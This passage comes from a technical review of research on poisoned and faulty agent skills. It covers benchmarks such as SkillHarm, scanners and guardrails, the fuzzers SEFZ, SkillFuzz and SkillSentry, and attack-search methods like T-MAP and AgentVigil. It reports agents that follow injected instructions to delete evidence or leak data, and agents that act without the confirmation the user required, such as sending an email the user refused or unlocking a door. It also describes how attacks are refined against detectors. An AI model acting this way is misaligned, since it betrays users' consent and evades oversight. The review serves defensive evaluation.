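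This still protected the user in those runs, but the protection may not last. Making the agent better at using skills would normally count as an improvement, but it could also expose the agent to many more of these attacks. If Opus 4.7 engaged as often as GPT-5.5 did in Codex (about 90% by the same calculation) and its conditional rate stayed at 41.5%, its ASR would be about 37%, four times what the benchmark measured.

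SkillHarm's results imply that Opus's engagement rate is much higher for immediate attacks, at about 66%, and that GPT-5.5's is 95%. In SkillsBench, where nobody was attacking the agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 used the skills supplied with a task in 68.2% of runs, and Codex with GPT-5.5 did so in 99.2%. Using any of a task's skills isn't quite the same as opening one particular file, but the similarity suggests that when these agents ignored poisoned files, they mostly did so out of habit, not because they had noticed anything wrong.

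How often agents use the skills available to them can vary a great deal. In *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026), agents with 83 skills available looked for faults in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. The Codex harness used skills in all 40 audits with GPT-5.5 but in none of them with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A poisoned skill in that collection could not have harmed the DeepSeek agent's user in these audits, even if the agent would have followed any instructions it read.

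### Why the conditional rate isn't a forecast

The 37% estimate assumes that the attacks Opus didn't encounter would have worked as often as those it did. The benchmark doesn't establish this, because Opus chose which files to open. It may have opened the skill mainly on tasks that were hard for it, where it was also more likely to follow instructions uncritically. Or it may have opened the skill because it was being careful, which would make it less likely than usual to comply.

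The type of file complicates matters further. An agent counts as engaged if it runs a poisoned script, even if it never reads the code. When the harm was immediate, attacks in scripts succeeded against Opus 4.7 in 69.6% of runs and attacks in documents in 20.8%. If the runs with engagement contained more than their share of scripts, the conditional rate would be too pessimistic about what would happen if Opus started reading more documents. (For Codex the pattern is reversed. GPT-5.4 succumbed to 88.7% of attacks in documents and 70.7% of those in scripts, so the researchers' general statement that scripts work better does not hold for every agent.)

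The deferred rate is based on only 41 engaged runs, so chance alone could put it anywhere from roughly 28% to 57%. The true uncertainty is larger because these runs come from a dozen pairs of tasks. A deferred attack can also fail in the first session, if the skill is never changed, or in the later one, if the agent doesn't use the changed file. A single conditional rate doesn't separate these two failures, although they call for different defences.

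A controlled experiment would vary engagement. One option is to have the user name the skill in a randomly chosen half of the runs and leave the choice to the agent in the rest. Another is to change only the skill's name and description, which determine whether an agent opens it, and keep the poisoned files the same. *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study of this kind with harmless skills, which would measure how often agents invoke a relevant skill as its metadata, the competing skills and the wording of the task vary, across 20,400 trials with four harnesses and two models. The paper also notes that completing a task doesn't show that the agent invoked the skill.

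Adding poisoned files to such a design would show how the ASR changes when agents use skills more. Until then, the conditional rate is best read as a warning that the low unconditional rate may understate the risk. It is good evidence that Opus 4.7 is vulnerable when it uses a poisoned file, but it does not reliably measure how vulnerable the model would be if it used every poisoned file.

### What the user sees

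Poisoning the skills made little difference to how often most agents completed their tasks, so a user who watches only for failed tasks might not notice an attack.

| Harness | Model | Clean skills | Poisoned skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6 | 45.0% | 45.1% |
| Claude Code | Opus 4.7 | 61.4% | 47.6% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 52.4% | 50.8% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3 Flash | 57.7% | 51.6% |
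| OpenCode | Qwen 3.6 27B | 33.0% | 29.5% |

*Share of user tasks completed in SkillHarm.*

Averaged over these six agents, the user's task succeeded in 48.1% of the runs where an immediate attack succeeded and in 37.9% of those where a deferred attack did. Many victims would therefore have received correct work. A failed task would have been only weak evidence of an attack, because these agents fail about half of the tasks anyway.

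Opus 4.7 is the exception, with a fall of 13.8 points. Ning and colleagues attribute this to its caution, since an agent that rejects a suspicious skill also loses the useful parts. Opus completed the user's task 61.4% of the time with clean skills, 52% when an immediate attack failed, and 39% when one succeeded. The rate was lowest in the runs where Opus did what the attacker wanted, so refusals probably don't explain the whole fall. Some of the attacks may have interfered with the user's task.

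The type of harm affects how likely an agent is to carry it out. Deleting evidence of earlier malicious activity was among the most successful goals, with success rates from 46.6% for Opus 4.7 to 95.9% for GPT-5.5 when the harm was immediate. Several agents were less likely to send data to an outside address. Opus did so in 19.6% of cases and Qwen 3.6 27B in 17.6%, but GPT-5.4 did so in 82.4%.

### Scanners, warnings and a guardrail

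The researchers first tested a defence that scans skills before use. They used Cisco's Skill Scanner, which relies on a language model the user chooses, and Snyk's Agent Scan. They counted a detection only if the scanner flagged the injected material, not something harmless in the skill.

| Scanner | Immediate attacks detected | Deferred attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Skill Scanner with Opus 4.7 | 55.6% | 68.8% |
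| Skill Scanner with GPT-5.5 | 21.5% | 5.2% |
| Agent Scan | 7.4% | 9.9% |

*Detection rates on SkillHarm.*

Skill Scanner caught more than two-thirds of the deferred attacks with Opus 4.7 but about one in twenty with GPT-5.5.

These rates depend on how the attacks were made. While designing an attack, Opus 4.7 could call a separate detector, also based on a language model, and revise anything it flagged. It called the detector 3.8 times per design on average. The scanners were therefore tested on skills that had already been through a similar check, and they would probably catch more attacks from a publisher who hadn't run one. The test is still fair, because real publishers can run public scanners on their own skills before release, but its results apply to attackers who prepare this way. The results also don't include a false-alarm rate on clean skills, so they don't show whether a registry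 could use the best scanner without rejecting many legitimate skills.

The second defence was a warning in the agent's standing instructions that skills might contain malicious content, along with directions to read them carefully and keep to the user's task. Attacks still succeeded more than 70% of the time against nearly all the agents. This looks worse than the result for SkillJect, where a similar instruction halved the success rate on GLM-4.7.

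However, this was a hard test, because Ning and colleagues used only the 30% of attacks within each type of harm that had succeeded most often across the six agents. A warning might well stop weaker attacks while having little effect on these, so the 70% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Each agent had also faced each attack only once, so some attacks were selected by luck and would succeed less often on a second run even without a warning. If the comparison used the original runs as its baseline, part of any improvement would come from this drop rather than from the warning.

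A runtime guardrail is a second model that checks each action before the agent carries it out. Two models reviewed 200 recorded trajectories and judged at each step whether to allow or block the action.

| Guardrail model | Immediate: attacks missed | Immediate: other runs blocked | Deferred: attacks missed | Deferred: other runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 4% | 42% | 12% | 40% |
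| Sonnet 5 | 36% | 26% | 44% | 14% |

*Guardrail results on SkillHarm trajectories.*

GPT-5.6 Terra caught nearly all the immediate attacks but also blocked 42% of the runs in which no attack had succeeded. Sonnet 5 blocked fewer of those runs but missed more than a third of the immediate attacks. At Terra's rates, if one run in a thousand involved a successful attack, the guardrail would stop more than 400 other runs for each attack it caught.

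In practice, guardrails might block less legitimate work than this suggests. The researchers call the other runs normal, but define them only by the absence of the harmful end state. An agent could have tried the attack and failed, or taken some of the steps towards it, and a guardrail would have been right to block it. Measuring how much legitimate work guardrails block would require runs with clean skills.

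The benefit might be lower too, since the guardrail judged recordings and the agents never had to respond to a block. In some SkillSafetyBench runs, the agent completed the attack even after a guardrail had blocked one of its commands. Terra's 4% miss rate is the share of successful attacks in which it would not have objected at any point. A live test would be needed to measure how often its objections would have prevented the harm.

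## Testing skills by fuzzing and controlled trial runs

Every harm measured so far was a goal someone had chosen beforehand. Without an attacker, there is no such goal, so a tester first has to decide what counts as a fault.

Fuzzing of ordinary software mostly avoids this problem, because a crash is a fault whatever the program is for. An agent that deletes the original PDFs after merging them hasn't crashed, and the deletion might be correct if the skill's instructions call for it. The tester needs something to compare the agent's behavior with, and three systems published between May and August 2026 each use something different. SEFZ uses the safety rules in the skill's own text, SkillFuzz uses the plan the agent would have made with no skills installed, and SkillSentry uses what the agent does on the same task without the skill.

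### Turning a written rule into a check

A smart-home skill on OpenClaw's registry tells the agent to always ask the user before locking or unlocking a door. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *No Attack Required*, found that when given a plain request to unlock the front door, the agent unlocked it without asking for confirmation. The skill's script had a confirmation step that waited for someone to type at a terminal, but the agent had no terminal input, and the script treated the missing answer as a yes. The skill also offered a general-purpose command that controlled the same lock without any check, and the agent used that command.

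SEFZ, their fuzzer, looks for such failures automatically. It records each run as a graph of events, such as tool calls, files opened and confirmation prompts, with links showing which event led to another or supplied its data. A language model helps label the events. The five basic labels mark events that handle outside input (*tainted*), touch sensitive data (*sens*), change something (*exec*), use login credentials (*cred*) or ask the user to confirm (*ask*).

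A safety rule then becomes a forbidden path through the graph, written as

$$\phi = (\pi_s, \pi_d, \Pi_g),$$

where $\pi_s$ gives the labels at the start of the path, $\pi_d$ the labels at the end, and $\Pi_g$ the labels of a step that would make the path acceptable. For the rule "deletions need the user's confirmation", these are *tainted*, the deletion subtype of *exec*, and *ask*. A run breaks the rule if some chain of events leads from the user's request to a deletion with no confirmation in between.

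The language model fills in a form with four fields (the restricted action, whether that action starts or ends the path, the required step, and any narrower type of action), and ordinary code converts the form into the path $\phi$. The model can still misread a rule, but a person can check the short form for mistakes. With the labels fixed, checking a run is a graph search that always gives the same answer.

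### Choosing the next request

Sonnet 4.6 reads the skill and writes the requests that start the search. The search then rewrites one user message at a time, using 16 kinds of edit in four families. The edits make the user's consent vaguer, give a reason to skip a required step, reword the restricted action, or choose a destination or amount just outside a limit. A simulated user continues the conversation for up to eight turns.

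Most runs break no rule, so a yes-or-no result would give the search little to work with. SEFZ instead gives a run a score $\rho$ of 1/3 if the start of a forbidden path occurs, 2/3 if the end occurs as well, and 1 if an unguarded chain connects them. The reward also includes $\mu$, the share of the run's event patterns that no earlier run had produced:

$$R = 0.7 \max_{\phi} \rho + 0.3\,\mu.$$

For example, an agent that asks properly before deleting a file scores 2/3, because both ends of the path occurred. If a fifth of the patterns in that run are new, the reward is about 0.53. The agent behaved well, but the request reached the right part of the skill and may be worth rewording.

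SEFZ uses the rewards to choose the next change by Thompson sampling, a standard method for dividing attempts among options of unknown value. It keeps a Beta distribution for each family of changes, plus one for some general rules that it checks on every skill. It draws a random value from each distribution and uses the option with the highest draw. It then adds $R$ to that option's $\alpha$ and $1 - R$ to its $\beta$, so it picks productive options more often but still tries the others occasionally. The prompts for later rewrites also include examples of messages that the agent accepted or refused.

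On a sample of 50 skills, the full method found violations in 17. It found them in 12 without the examples, in 11 with random choices instead of Thompson sampling, and in 8 with fixed paraphrase templates instead of rewriting by the model. Each variant changed only one component, a comparison that SkillAttack's evaluation lacks. However, the examples and the sampling account for only five and six skills, respectively, and some of that difference could be due to chance.

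### What the 120 violations show

Li, Wen and colleagues began with all 13,433 skills on the registry in March 2026 and kept 402 that state explicit safety rules, can change something, handle sensitive resources and include code that runs. SEFZ found violations in 120 of them, or 29.9%, after an average of 11 minutes per skill. That rate applies only to the filtered skills, which make up 3% of the registry. Because SEFZ looks for violations of a skill's stated rules, the filter excluded skills that state none, including some by the most careless authors.

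Even among the 402, the rate doesn't measure how often users would run into a violation. SEFZ tries up to 50 inputs per skill and runs each one three times. A failure with a 1% chance in each run would appear at least once in 78% of 150-run searches. Searching this heavily is fine for finding bugs, but merging the three runs of each input is harder to defend, because events from different runs could form a chain that the agent never followed.

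It's also unclear how many of the violations happened without an attack. In some of the rewritten requests, the user claims urgency, authority or someone else's approval. The researchers count these as benign because honest people say such things and an agent usually can't check them. That seems fair for the owner of a smart lock, but much less so for a customer of the document assistant who falsely claims to own another customer's file. The checks can also be very strict about consent. If a skill accepts only certain words as confirmation, an agent that acts on a hesitant yes may break the rule, even though many users would say they had agreed. The results don't separate these cases from plain requests like the one to unlock the door.

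They also don't separate the skills' own rules from the general rules, which cover things like deleting without confirmation even when the skill's author never mentioned it. Some of the 120 skills may therefore have broken a rule that wasn't written in them.

The researchers did not measure a false-positive rate. They acknowledge that broad labels can make a permitted action look like a forbidden one, but report very few such cases. They disclosed previously unknown violations in 26 skills. By the time they submitted the paper, maintainers or the platform had confirmed three, and the platform had treated the door-lock skill as urgent and temporarily hidden it. Maintainers can be slow to answer, so the three confirmations are little evidence of whether the other 23 reports are correct.

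The individual cases are more convincing than the percentage. In one, an email skill required a "yes" before sending. The user refused, and the agent sent the message anyway, reasoning that the user had already agreed by supplying the subject and text. In another, a skill's instructions were to publish documents with a special flag, but the command they named didn't exist. The agent instead published a document through a route with no confirmation step.

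A careful reader of the skill could easily miss such faults. Opus 4.6 judged every safety rule well written in 46 of the 120 skills with violations. A rule that requires "explicit approval" sounds clear but doesn't specify whether an earlier message counts. Skill authors could fix many of these cases by saying exactly what counts as confirmation and what the agent should do without a terminal.

### Too many combinations to run

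SEFZ tests one skill at a time, but people install several. *Stealth Apart, Harm Together* (2026) describes attacks in which harm emerges only when several skills run together. Combinations of honestly written skills can cause trouble too, and there are far too many to try them all. For 100 skills,

$$\binom{100}{2} = 4{,}950, \qquad \binom{100}{3} = 161{,}700, \qquad \binom{100}{5} = 75{,}287{,}520.$$

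For a single task, at one minute per combination, testing the pairs would take about three and a half days, the triples 112 days, and the sets of five 143 years.

A tester could narrow the list by looking at what each skill is able to do. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) examined all 211,575 pairs of 651 skills that had each passed an individual check. They flagged a pair if the two skills together had a risky set of abilities, such as reading files and sending data over the network. This flagged 47,075 pairs, or 22%. A human reviewer checked 200 of them with help from two language models, and the results imply that only about 18% of all the flagged pairs were real risks. The method takes little effort, but it still leaves testers with many pairs to check, most of them probably harmless.

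Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SkillFuzz*, have the agent write a plan for each combination without carrying it out. A registry could do this before publishing a skill, with no access to users' files or tools. SkillFuzz gives a planning model a task and the instructions of several skills, then compares its plan $\pi_{\mathbf{s}}$ with the plan $\pi_0$ that it writes with no skills. The difference, called drift, is

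$$\delta = 1 - \text{sim}\big(E(\pi_0), E(\pi_{\mathbf{s}})\big),$$

where $E$ converts a text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and *sim* measures how similar two lists are. If the drift is at least 0.15, GPT-4o-mini looks in the plan for "implicit intents", objectives that neither the task nor any single skill calls for.

To guide the search, a language model first summarises what each skill requires, changes, and is meant to leave unchanged. SkillFuzz drops skills unrelated to the task and starts with single skills, random sets, and pairs whose summaries conflict, for instance because both skills modify the same thing. It then adds one skill at a time, up to five, and returns more often to combinations that produced new objectives with high drift. After finding an objective, it favours skills whose summaries are close to it in meaning.

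The experiment used 196 skills from SkillsBench, ten tasks and eight planning models. With 200 search steps per task, it found 1,188 unintended objectives, counting each model and task separately. Totals per model ranged from 40 for GPT-4.1-mini to 257 for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Among three DeepSeek models built the same way, the larger ones produced fewer. All eight models are small or fairly old by late 2026, so a current agent might produce fewer unintended objectives.

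A longer comparison of search methods used one task and the 7-billion-parameter model, the most prone to drift of the eight.

| Search method | Objectives found | With drift of at least 0.5 | Average skills per combination | Pairs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillFuzz | 116 | 90 | 4.28 | 39.7% |
| Random combinations | 121 | 64 | 3.05 | 94.5% |
| SkillFuzz without the skill summaries | 101 | 55 | 4.56 | 12.8% |
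| Rewarding drift only | 105 | 37 | 2.14 | 43.4% |
| Rewarding new objectives only | 106 | 31 | 2.82 | 50.6% |
| Steering away from earlier finds | 67 | 40 | 4.64 | 5.5% |

*Results of 1,000 search steps on a financial-report task.*

Random search found slightly more objectives than SkillFuzz, but fewer with high drift. Part of the difference could come from its smaller skill combinations, since the share of plans with high drift rises from about 5% with one skill to 66.5% with five. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the version without summaries used even larger combinations than SkillFuzz and found only 55 high-drift objectives.

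### Would a harmful plan lead to harm?

Hu and colleagues call drift of 0.5 or more "severe", but drift measures how much a plan changed, and skills are supposed to change plans. In one of their examples, two skills for producing speech led a planner to turn an edited PDF into an audio file nobody had asked for, which changes the plan a lot but does little harm. A plan that adds one line uploading the PDF to a stranger could have much lower drift, and SkillFuzz would never examine it if the drift stayed under 0.15.

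To see whether the plans predicted what an agent would do, the researchers took the 98 combinations they considered riskiest and ran them in a sandbox. A Claude-based agent received the skills and made its own plan. GPT-4o-mini judged that the predicted objective appeared in 80.6% of the runs, so most of these objectives were not just quirks of one planner's wording. However, GPT-4o-mini had also identified the objectives originally, so it might have repeated its own mistakes.

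The 80.6% also applies only to the top of the list. The researchers didn't run a sample of low-drift combinations, so the study can't show how many harmful ones SkillFuzz missed. Nor did they repeat the 98 runs with each skill on its own. In another example, several speech-recognition skills led to a plan that sent a user's audio to an outside transcription service. That could expose a private recording, but one of those skills might have done the same alone.

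An agent may not carry out a harmful plan, because it changes course or lacks permission. It can also cause harm after producing a plan that looks harmless. A plan to run a skill's script, for example, doesn't show what the script does, and SkillFuzz reads only the skill's instructions. Hu and colleagues note that an agent that concealed its aims in the plan would also escape detection. Plans are therefore a reasonable way to choose which combinations to run first, but a harmless-looking plan shouldn't count as a pass.

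In *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) measured harm by checking for changes in a mock environment. In 150 cases, they paired a skill that finds a target, such as a device on a network, with a skill that can act on it. Averaged over nine models, the harmful change occurred in 33.6% of runs with both skills, 1.4% with only the acting skill and none with only the finding skill. This contrast is partly built into the test, which counts harm only when the agent finds a target and then acts on that same target. The differences between models are more informative. With the same pairs of skills, the rate was zero for Opus 4.5 and 91.5% for DeepSeek-V4, so a registry that tested combinations on one model could badly misjudge the risk to users of another.

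### Running the task without the skill

Harm that occurs with a skill installed may have another cause. Wang and colleagues gave six models a direct request to download and run a program, and varied only the skills in the system prompt. The models had no tools, so the test measured only whether they agreed. They complied in 11 of 18 trials with a pair of skills flagged for this danger, in 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair, and in 17 of 18 with no skills. Without the no-skills trials, the flagged pair would have looked responsible for behavior that was more common when no skills were present.

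*SkillSentry* (Li, Ying et al., 2026) builds this control into a test for individual skills. It first infers from the skill's description what the task requires (the "capability contract"). It then reads the skill's files for behavior that might go beyond those requirements, and plans a test for each suspicion. For example, if the PDF skill contained code that seemed to look for stored passwords, the test would add a fake password to the computer, since the code may do nothing if there is no password to find.

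The agent performs the same task in four runs from matched starting states. Two take place in an ordinary environment and two in one with the decoy, and in each environment the agent works once with the skill and once without it. If $E(w, s)$ is the set of effects completed in environment $w$ with skill $s$, and $E(w, \varnothing)$ the set completed without it, the effects attributed to the skill are

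$$D_w = E(w, s) \setminus E(w, \varnothing).$$

For example, the agent might delete the original PDFs in all four runs but copy the fake password only in the run with both the skill and the decoy. The deletions cancel out because they happen even without the skill. That leaves the copied password, and comparing the environments with and without the decoy shows that the decoy triggered the copying.

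A package scan can't show whether a skill caused an effect, because that depends on what would have happened without the skill, and the skill's files don't contain that information. For example, a scan can find code that deletes files, but it can't show that the agent wouldn't have deleted them anyway.

The comparison doesn't establish that the effect is wrong, because the skill's useful work also appears only when the skill is present. SkillSentry therefore also checks completed effects against the contract, and reports a skill as unsafe only if one falls outside it. If a run never reaches the suspected behavior, the verdict is "unresolved". An unopened file is therefore not treated as evidence of safety, which was a problem in interpreting SkillHarm's results.

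Agents vary from run to run, so comparing a single run with the skill to a single run without it can be misleading. If an agent takes some action with probability $q$ whether or not the skill is present, there is a $q(1 - q)$ chance that the action appears only in the run with the skill. For $q = 0.3$, that is 21%. The chance of this happening in both of two independent pairs is about 4%. SkillSentry repeats suspicious operations before reporting them, and the repetition would ideally include the run without the skill.

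### How well the comparison works

SkillSentry detected 99.5% of the skills in a collection that contained only harmful ones. On two mixed collections, it detected 96.1% and 94.7% of the harmful skills and wrongly flagged 4.2% and 2.3% of the clean ones. The best package scanner did slightly better overall on the second mixed collection but flagged nearly half the clean skills in the first. If one in a hundred skills on a registry were harmful and SkillSentry performed as it did on the first mixed collection, about four in five of the skills it flagged would be clean. The published rates don't show how many tests ended unresolved.

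Leaving out the runs without the skill raised the average false-positive rate on the mixed collections from 3.2% to 10%. That supports using a control, though perhaps only weakly, because the separate rates of 8% and 12% would fit samples of 25 clean skills each, which would mean two and three false alarms. This version also missed more harmful skills, which is odd because the control runs are meant to discard findings. Perhaps the final check depended on the comparison and rejected real harms without it.

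Trial runs also depended heavily on the package analysis that guided them. Without it, SkillSentry detected only 8% and 4% of the harmful skills in the mixed collections, because general tasks rarely triggered the hidden behavior. Since the runs test what the analysis flags, any harm it misses will probably go untested. The combination is also resource-intensive, taking about two minutes and 188,000 input tokens per skill in one sample.

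One skill in the tests was described as deleting its temporary files only after the user confirmed. SkillSentry put decoy files in the folder and didn't confirm. The files were deleted in the run with the skill but not in the run without it. The package scanner had accepted the description, although the script contained no confirmation step. SkillSentry labelled the skill "malicious", which goes further than the evidence, because a careless author could have produced the same result. SEFZ would call this behaviour a specification violation.

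The test environment limits the results too. Li, Ying and colleagues describe it as simulated by a language model, so an effect that is complete in the test might fail on a real computer, and a skill might behave differently with real services. The contract is also a model's interpretation of the skill's description, and two models could reasonably disagree about what a vague description permits.

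The same comparison is useful for ordinary quality testing. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) changes only the skill, keeping the task, model and starting state fixed, to separate failures caused by the skill from those caused by a hard task or a weak model. In 513 paired runs, *Skill or Skip?* (2026) found that enabling skills improved the outcome in 13.5%, spoiled an otherwise correct run in 8.4% and had no clear effect in 78.2%. But a skill can change what an agent does without changing its test results. *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) points out that a skill can help an agent find the right file and also lead it to write an unnecessary one, while the share of tests passed stays the same.

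The number of conditions grows quickly when the comparison is extended to combinations of skills. To show that two skills cause harm only together, a tester needs runs with neither skill, with each one alone and with both, as in the experiment by Xie and colleagues. For $k$ skills, the full comparison has $2^k$ conditions, or 32 for the sets of five that SkillFuzz can reach, before any repetition or decoys. Removing one skill at a time from a harmful set of five would take only five more conditions. If the harm disappeared each time, that would be good evidence that it depended on all five.

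## Search algorithms tested on agents with other kinds of tools

SkillAttack and SkillJect revise an attack after each failure, but neither carries lessons over from one skill to the next. Researchers have tried other search designs on agents that use ordinary tools, such as functions for sending an email or running code. None of these agents was tested with skills, so the attack success rates do not measure how safe skills are. The studies are still useful here because some include comparisons that the skill studies lack. *JailbreakSkill* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives skills to the attacking system and aims it at plain language models, so it doesn't test skills as targets either.

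### An archive of attacks

*T-MAP* (March 2026) adapts MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that keeps the best solution of each kind as well as the best overall. T-MAP's archive is a grid of 64 cells. The eight rows are kinds of harm, such as leaking data or disrupting a service, and the eight columns are styles of attack, such as role play or a false claim of authority. Each cell holds the best prompt found so far for that harm and style, along with the trajectory it produced.

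A judge model gives each trajectory a level from 0 to 3. At level 0 the agent refuses or calls no tools, at level 1 its tool calls fail, at level 2 it completes part of the harm, and at level 3 it completes all of it. The search starts by writing and running one prompt for every cell. It then repeatedly picks a parent cell whose attack has reached at least level 1 and a random target cell. One model uses the two trajectories to identify what helped the parent's attack and what went wrong with the target's. Another uses these findings to write a new prompt for the target cell.

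In this invented example with nine cells, the parent is the leak that uses false authority, and the target is the deletion that uses role play.

| | Role play | False authority | Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak data | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Delete data | 0 → 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Disrupt a service | 0 | 1 | 0 |

*An invented archive. The numbers are levels, and the arrow marks one update.*

The agent tries to delete the files but gets an error, so the new deletion attack only reaches level 1. It still replaces the old attack, which the agent had refused. The search discards a new attack if it scores lower than the old one. If the two tie, the judge compares their trajectories and keeps the attack that got closer to the harm.

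A search that kept the three best attacks in the whole grid would now hold three ways of leaking data and no deletions. In the archive, the deletion competes only with attacks in its own cell, so it survives and can become a parent itself. The final score also favours variety. If $\ell_{c,s}$ is the level reached in the cell for harm $c$ and style $s$, the attack realization rate is

$$\text{ARR} = \frac{1}{64} \sum_{c,s} \mathbf{1}[\ell_{c,s} = 3].$$

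This score counts each combination of harm and style once, so a second successful leak in the same style adds nothing, but the first successful deletion does. The variety can be superficial, though, because one harm achieved in eight styles counts as eight successes even if the agent makes the same tool calls every time.

The model that writes the prompts also receives a "tool call graph", which summarises every run so far. For each pair of tools that the agent has called one after the other, the graph records how often the step worked, how often it failed, and why. The model can then write prompts that target sequences that have worked before and avoid ones that ended in errors.

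### Repetition, refinement and borrowing

The main target was an agent running GPT-5-mini, tested in five environments with tools for Slack, Gmail, code execution, web browsing (Playwright) and file system access. The agent reached the tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside software. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the attacks, analysed the trajectories and judged the results.

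T-MAP generated 300 new prompts in each environment, or nearly five per cell. Three of the four baselines generated the same number. One wrote new prompts without feedback, one refined each cell's attack using that attack's own trajectory, and one adapted successful attacks from other cells without analysing trajectories.

| Search method | Code | Slack | Gmail | Browser | Files | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
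| One prompt per cell | 1.6% | 2.6% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 5.2% | 2.3% |
| Fresh prompts | 6.2% | 9.9% | 4.7% | 1.6% | 30.2% | 10.5% |
| Refinement within a cell | 8.3% | 11.4% | 9.3% | 6.2% | 38.0% | 14.6% |
| Evolution without trajectories | 33.3% | 15.1% | 10.9% | 1.6% | 51.0% | 22.4% |
| T-MAP | 55.2% | 64.6% | 43.2% | 25.0% | 85.9% | 54.8% |

*Share of archive cells with a fully realized attack, averaged over three runs. The last column is calculated from the others.*

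SkillAttack lacked a baseline like the "fresh prompts" row. Refining an attack from its own trajectory, which is close to what SkillAttack does, scored only about four points higher than that baseline. The gain from SkillAttack's feedback could be different, because SkillAttack also had an audit of each skill to work from, but the result shows that a sensible-looking feedback loop can add little to repeated attempts. T-MAP did much better by combining trajectories with what had worked in other cells.

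The paper's headline figure for T-MAP is 57.8%, compared with 32.5% for evolution without trajectories, both from a single run in each environment. T-MAP's lead is larger in the three-run averages. However, the comparison matches the methods only on the number of prompts they generate. T-MAP also calls its attacking models several extra times per prompt to analyse trajectories and update the graph, so a tester with a fixed budget could generate more fresh prompts than T-MAP prompts.

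In the main runs, evolution without trajectories lowered the final refusal rate to 23.1%, but only 42% of the attacks that weren't refused were fully realized. T-MAP had a final refusal rate of 12.5%, and 66% of its attacks that weren't refused were fully realized. The trajectories seem to help most with getting the agent to complete a workable series of tool calls.

T-MAP also found a wider range of attacks, averaging 21.8 distinct successful tool sequences per environment, compared with 12.8 for evolution without trajectories and 6.0 for fresh prompts. Much of this difference is because T-MAP had more successes. It filled about 37 cells per environment and fresh prompts filled about six, so T-MAP's successes were probably more repetitive than those from fresh prompts. That would make sense for a search that favours sequences that have worked before. The wording of its attacks was more varied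 than that of any baseline.

### Which parts of T-MAP matter

In the ablations, removing the tool call graph lowered the average ARR from 58.4% to 45.7% and raised the share of attacks that ended in tool errors from 11.0% to 20.1%. Removing the comparison of parent and target trajectories lowered the average ARR to 49.8% and raised refusals from 11.9% to 15.6%. The three-run results suggest that an average over five environments varies by two or three points between runs, so both drops are probably real. Both ablated versions did far better than evolution without trajectories.

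Changing the attacking model had an even larger effect. With T-MAP's design unchanged, replacing DeepSeek-V3.2 as the attacker in the code environment cut the ARR from 56.2% to between 18.8% and 32.8%, depending on the replacement. Weaker models wrote poorer attacks and analyses, and models with more safety training refused to write attacks more often. If a red-teaming tool's attacking model is weak or often refuses, the tool could therefore report a low score even for a target that is easy to attack.

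The researchers also ran T-MAP in the code environment against nine target models, and it beat the one-prompt and evolutionary baselines on all of them. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 refused relatively often, while Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 were more vulnerable. Attacks found on GPT-5.2 worked on most of the other models, but the measure was generous because it counted an attack as successful if any of five runs reached level 3.

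Skills usually come in groups, so the tests with several sets of tools are also relevant. In these tests, the agent had two or three of the environments at once, for example Gmail, code and files. Most methods did worse than in single environments, but T-MAP still did best. Of the distinct tool sequences it found, 46% used tools from more than one environment, compared with 14% to 23% for the baselines.

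These figures depend on the judge, which also guides the search. On 96 trajectories, its levels correlated well with those of human annotators (0.83). It was stricter at the top of the scale, assigning level 2 to 29.8% of the attacks that humans put at level 3. The tests also ran in sandboxes without the permission checks and user confirmations that many real deployments have.

### Choosing which candidate to vary

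T-MAP picks its target cell at random, whereas *AgentVigil* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025), a search method for prompt injections planted in emails and web pages, concentrates on choosing which earlier attack to build on. It assumes that the attacker can see whether an injection worked but not how the agent reached its decision, so the attacker has no trajectory to diagnose.

The search works on templates that can carry different malicious goals, and arranges them in a tree that shows which came from which. It chooses the next template to vary with UCB1, a standard rule for balancing proven options against neglected ones:

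$$U_i = r_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i}}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of template $i$, $n_i$ the number of times the search has visited it, $N$ the total number of visits, and $c$ the weight given to exploration. The second term shrinks as a template gets more visits. Each trial also counts as a visit to the template's ancestors, which pushes the search away from families it has already explored heavily. The score $r_i$ combines the template's success rate with a bonus for breaking tasks that no earlier template had broken. Like an archive, the bonus rewards variety, but in the tasks the attack works on instead of its style.

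AgentDojo's handwritten attacks succeeded 38% of the time on 142 of the benchmark's tasks, against an agent running o3-mini. AgentVigil's starting templates reached 63%, and ten rounds of search raised this to 71%, so most of the gain came before the search began. On web-browsing tasks with GPT-4o, the three figures were 36%, 54% and 70%, and the search contributed about half the gain. The search improved more slowly when random choice replaced both the scoring and the selection rule, but because this ablation changed both at once, it doesn't show what the tree contributes.

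Wang and colleagues also tested the five best templates on tasks the search hadn't used, counting a success if any of the five worked. The templates remained effective, succeeding 65% of the time against o3-mini (versus 34% for the handwritten attacks) and 59% against GPT-4o on web tasks (versus 44%). On the unused AgentDojo tasks, the templates refined on o3-mini did worse than the handwritten attacks against two other models, succeeding 19% of the time against GPT-4o (versus 25%) and 4% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet (versus 8%). SkillJect's poisoned skills were also less effective against models they had not been refined on.

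One agent defended against attacks by repeating the user's instructions after every tool call. AgentVigil's existing templates succeeded against it only 12% of the time, compared with 71% without the defence. When Wang and colleagues ran the search again with the defence in place, the success rate was 74%. Testing only the existing templates would have made the defence seem much more effective than it was. SkillJect's test of a security directive may not have included a second search like this.

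### Memory and a sandbox

Guo, Xie and colleagues (2025) built RedCodeAgent to test agents that write and run code. It keeps a memory of successful attacks and checks this memory before each new task. Its attacking agent, based on GPT-4o-mini, can query the target directly or first change the request with one of five tools. Four are existing jailbreak methods, and the fifth finds another way to code the same action.

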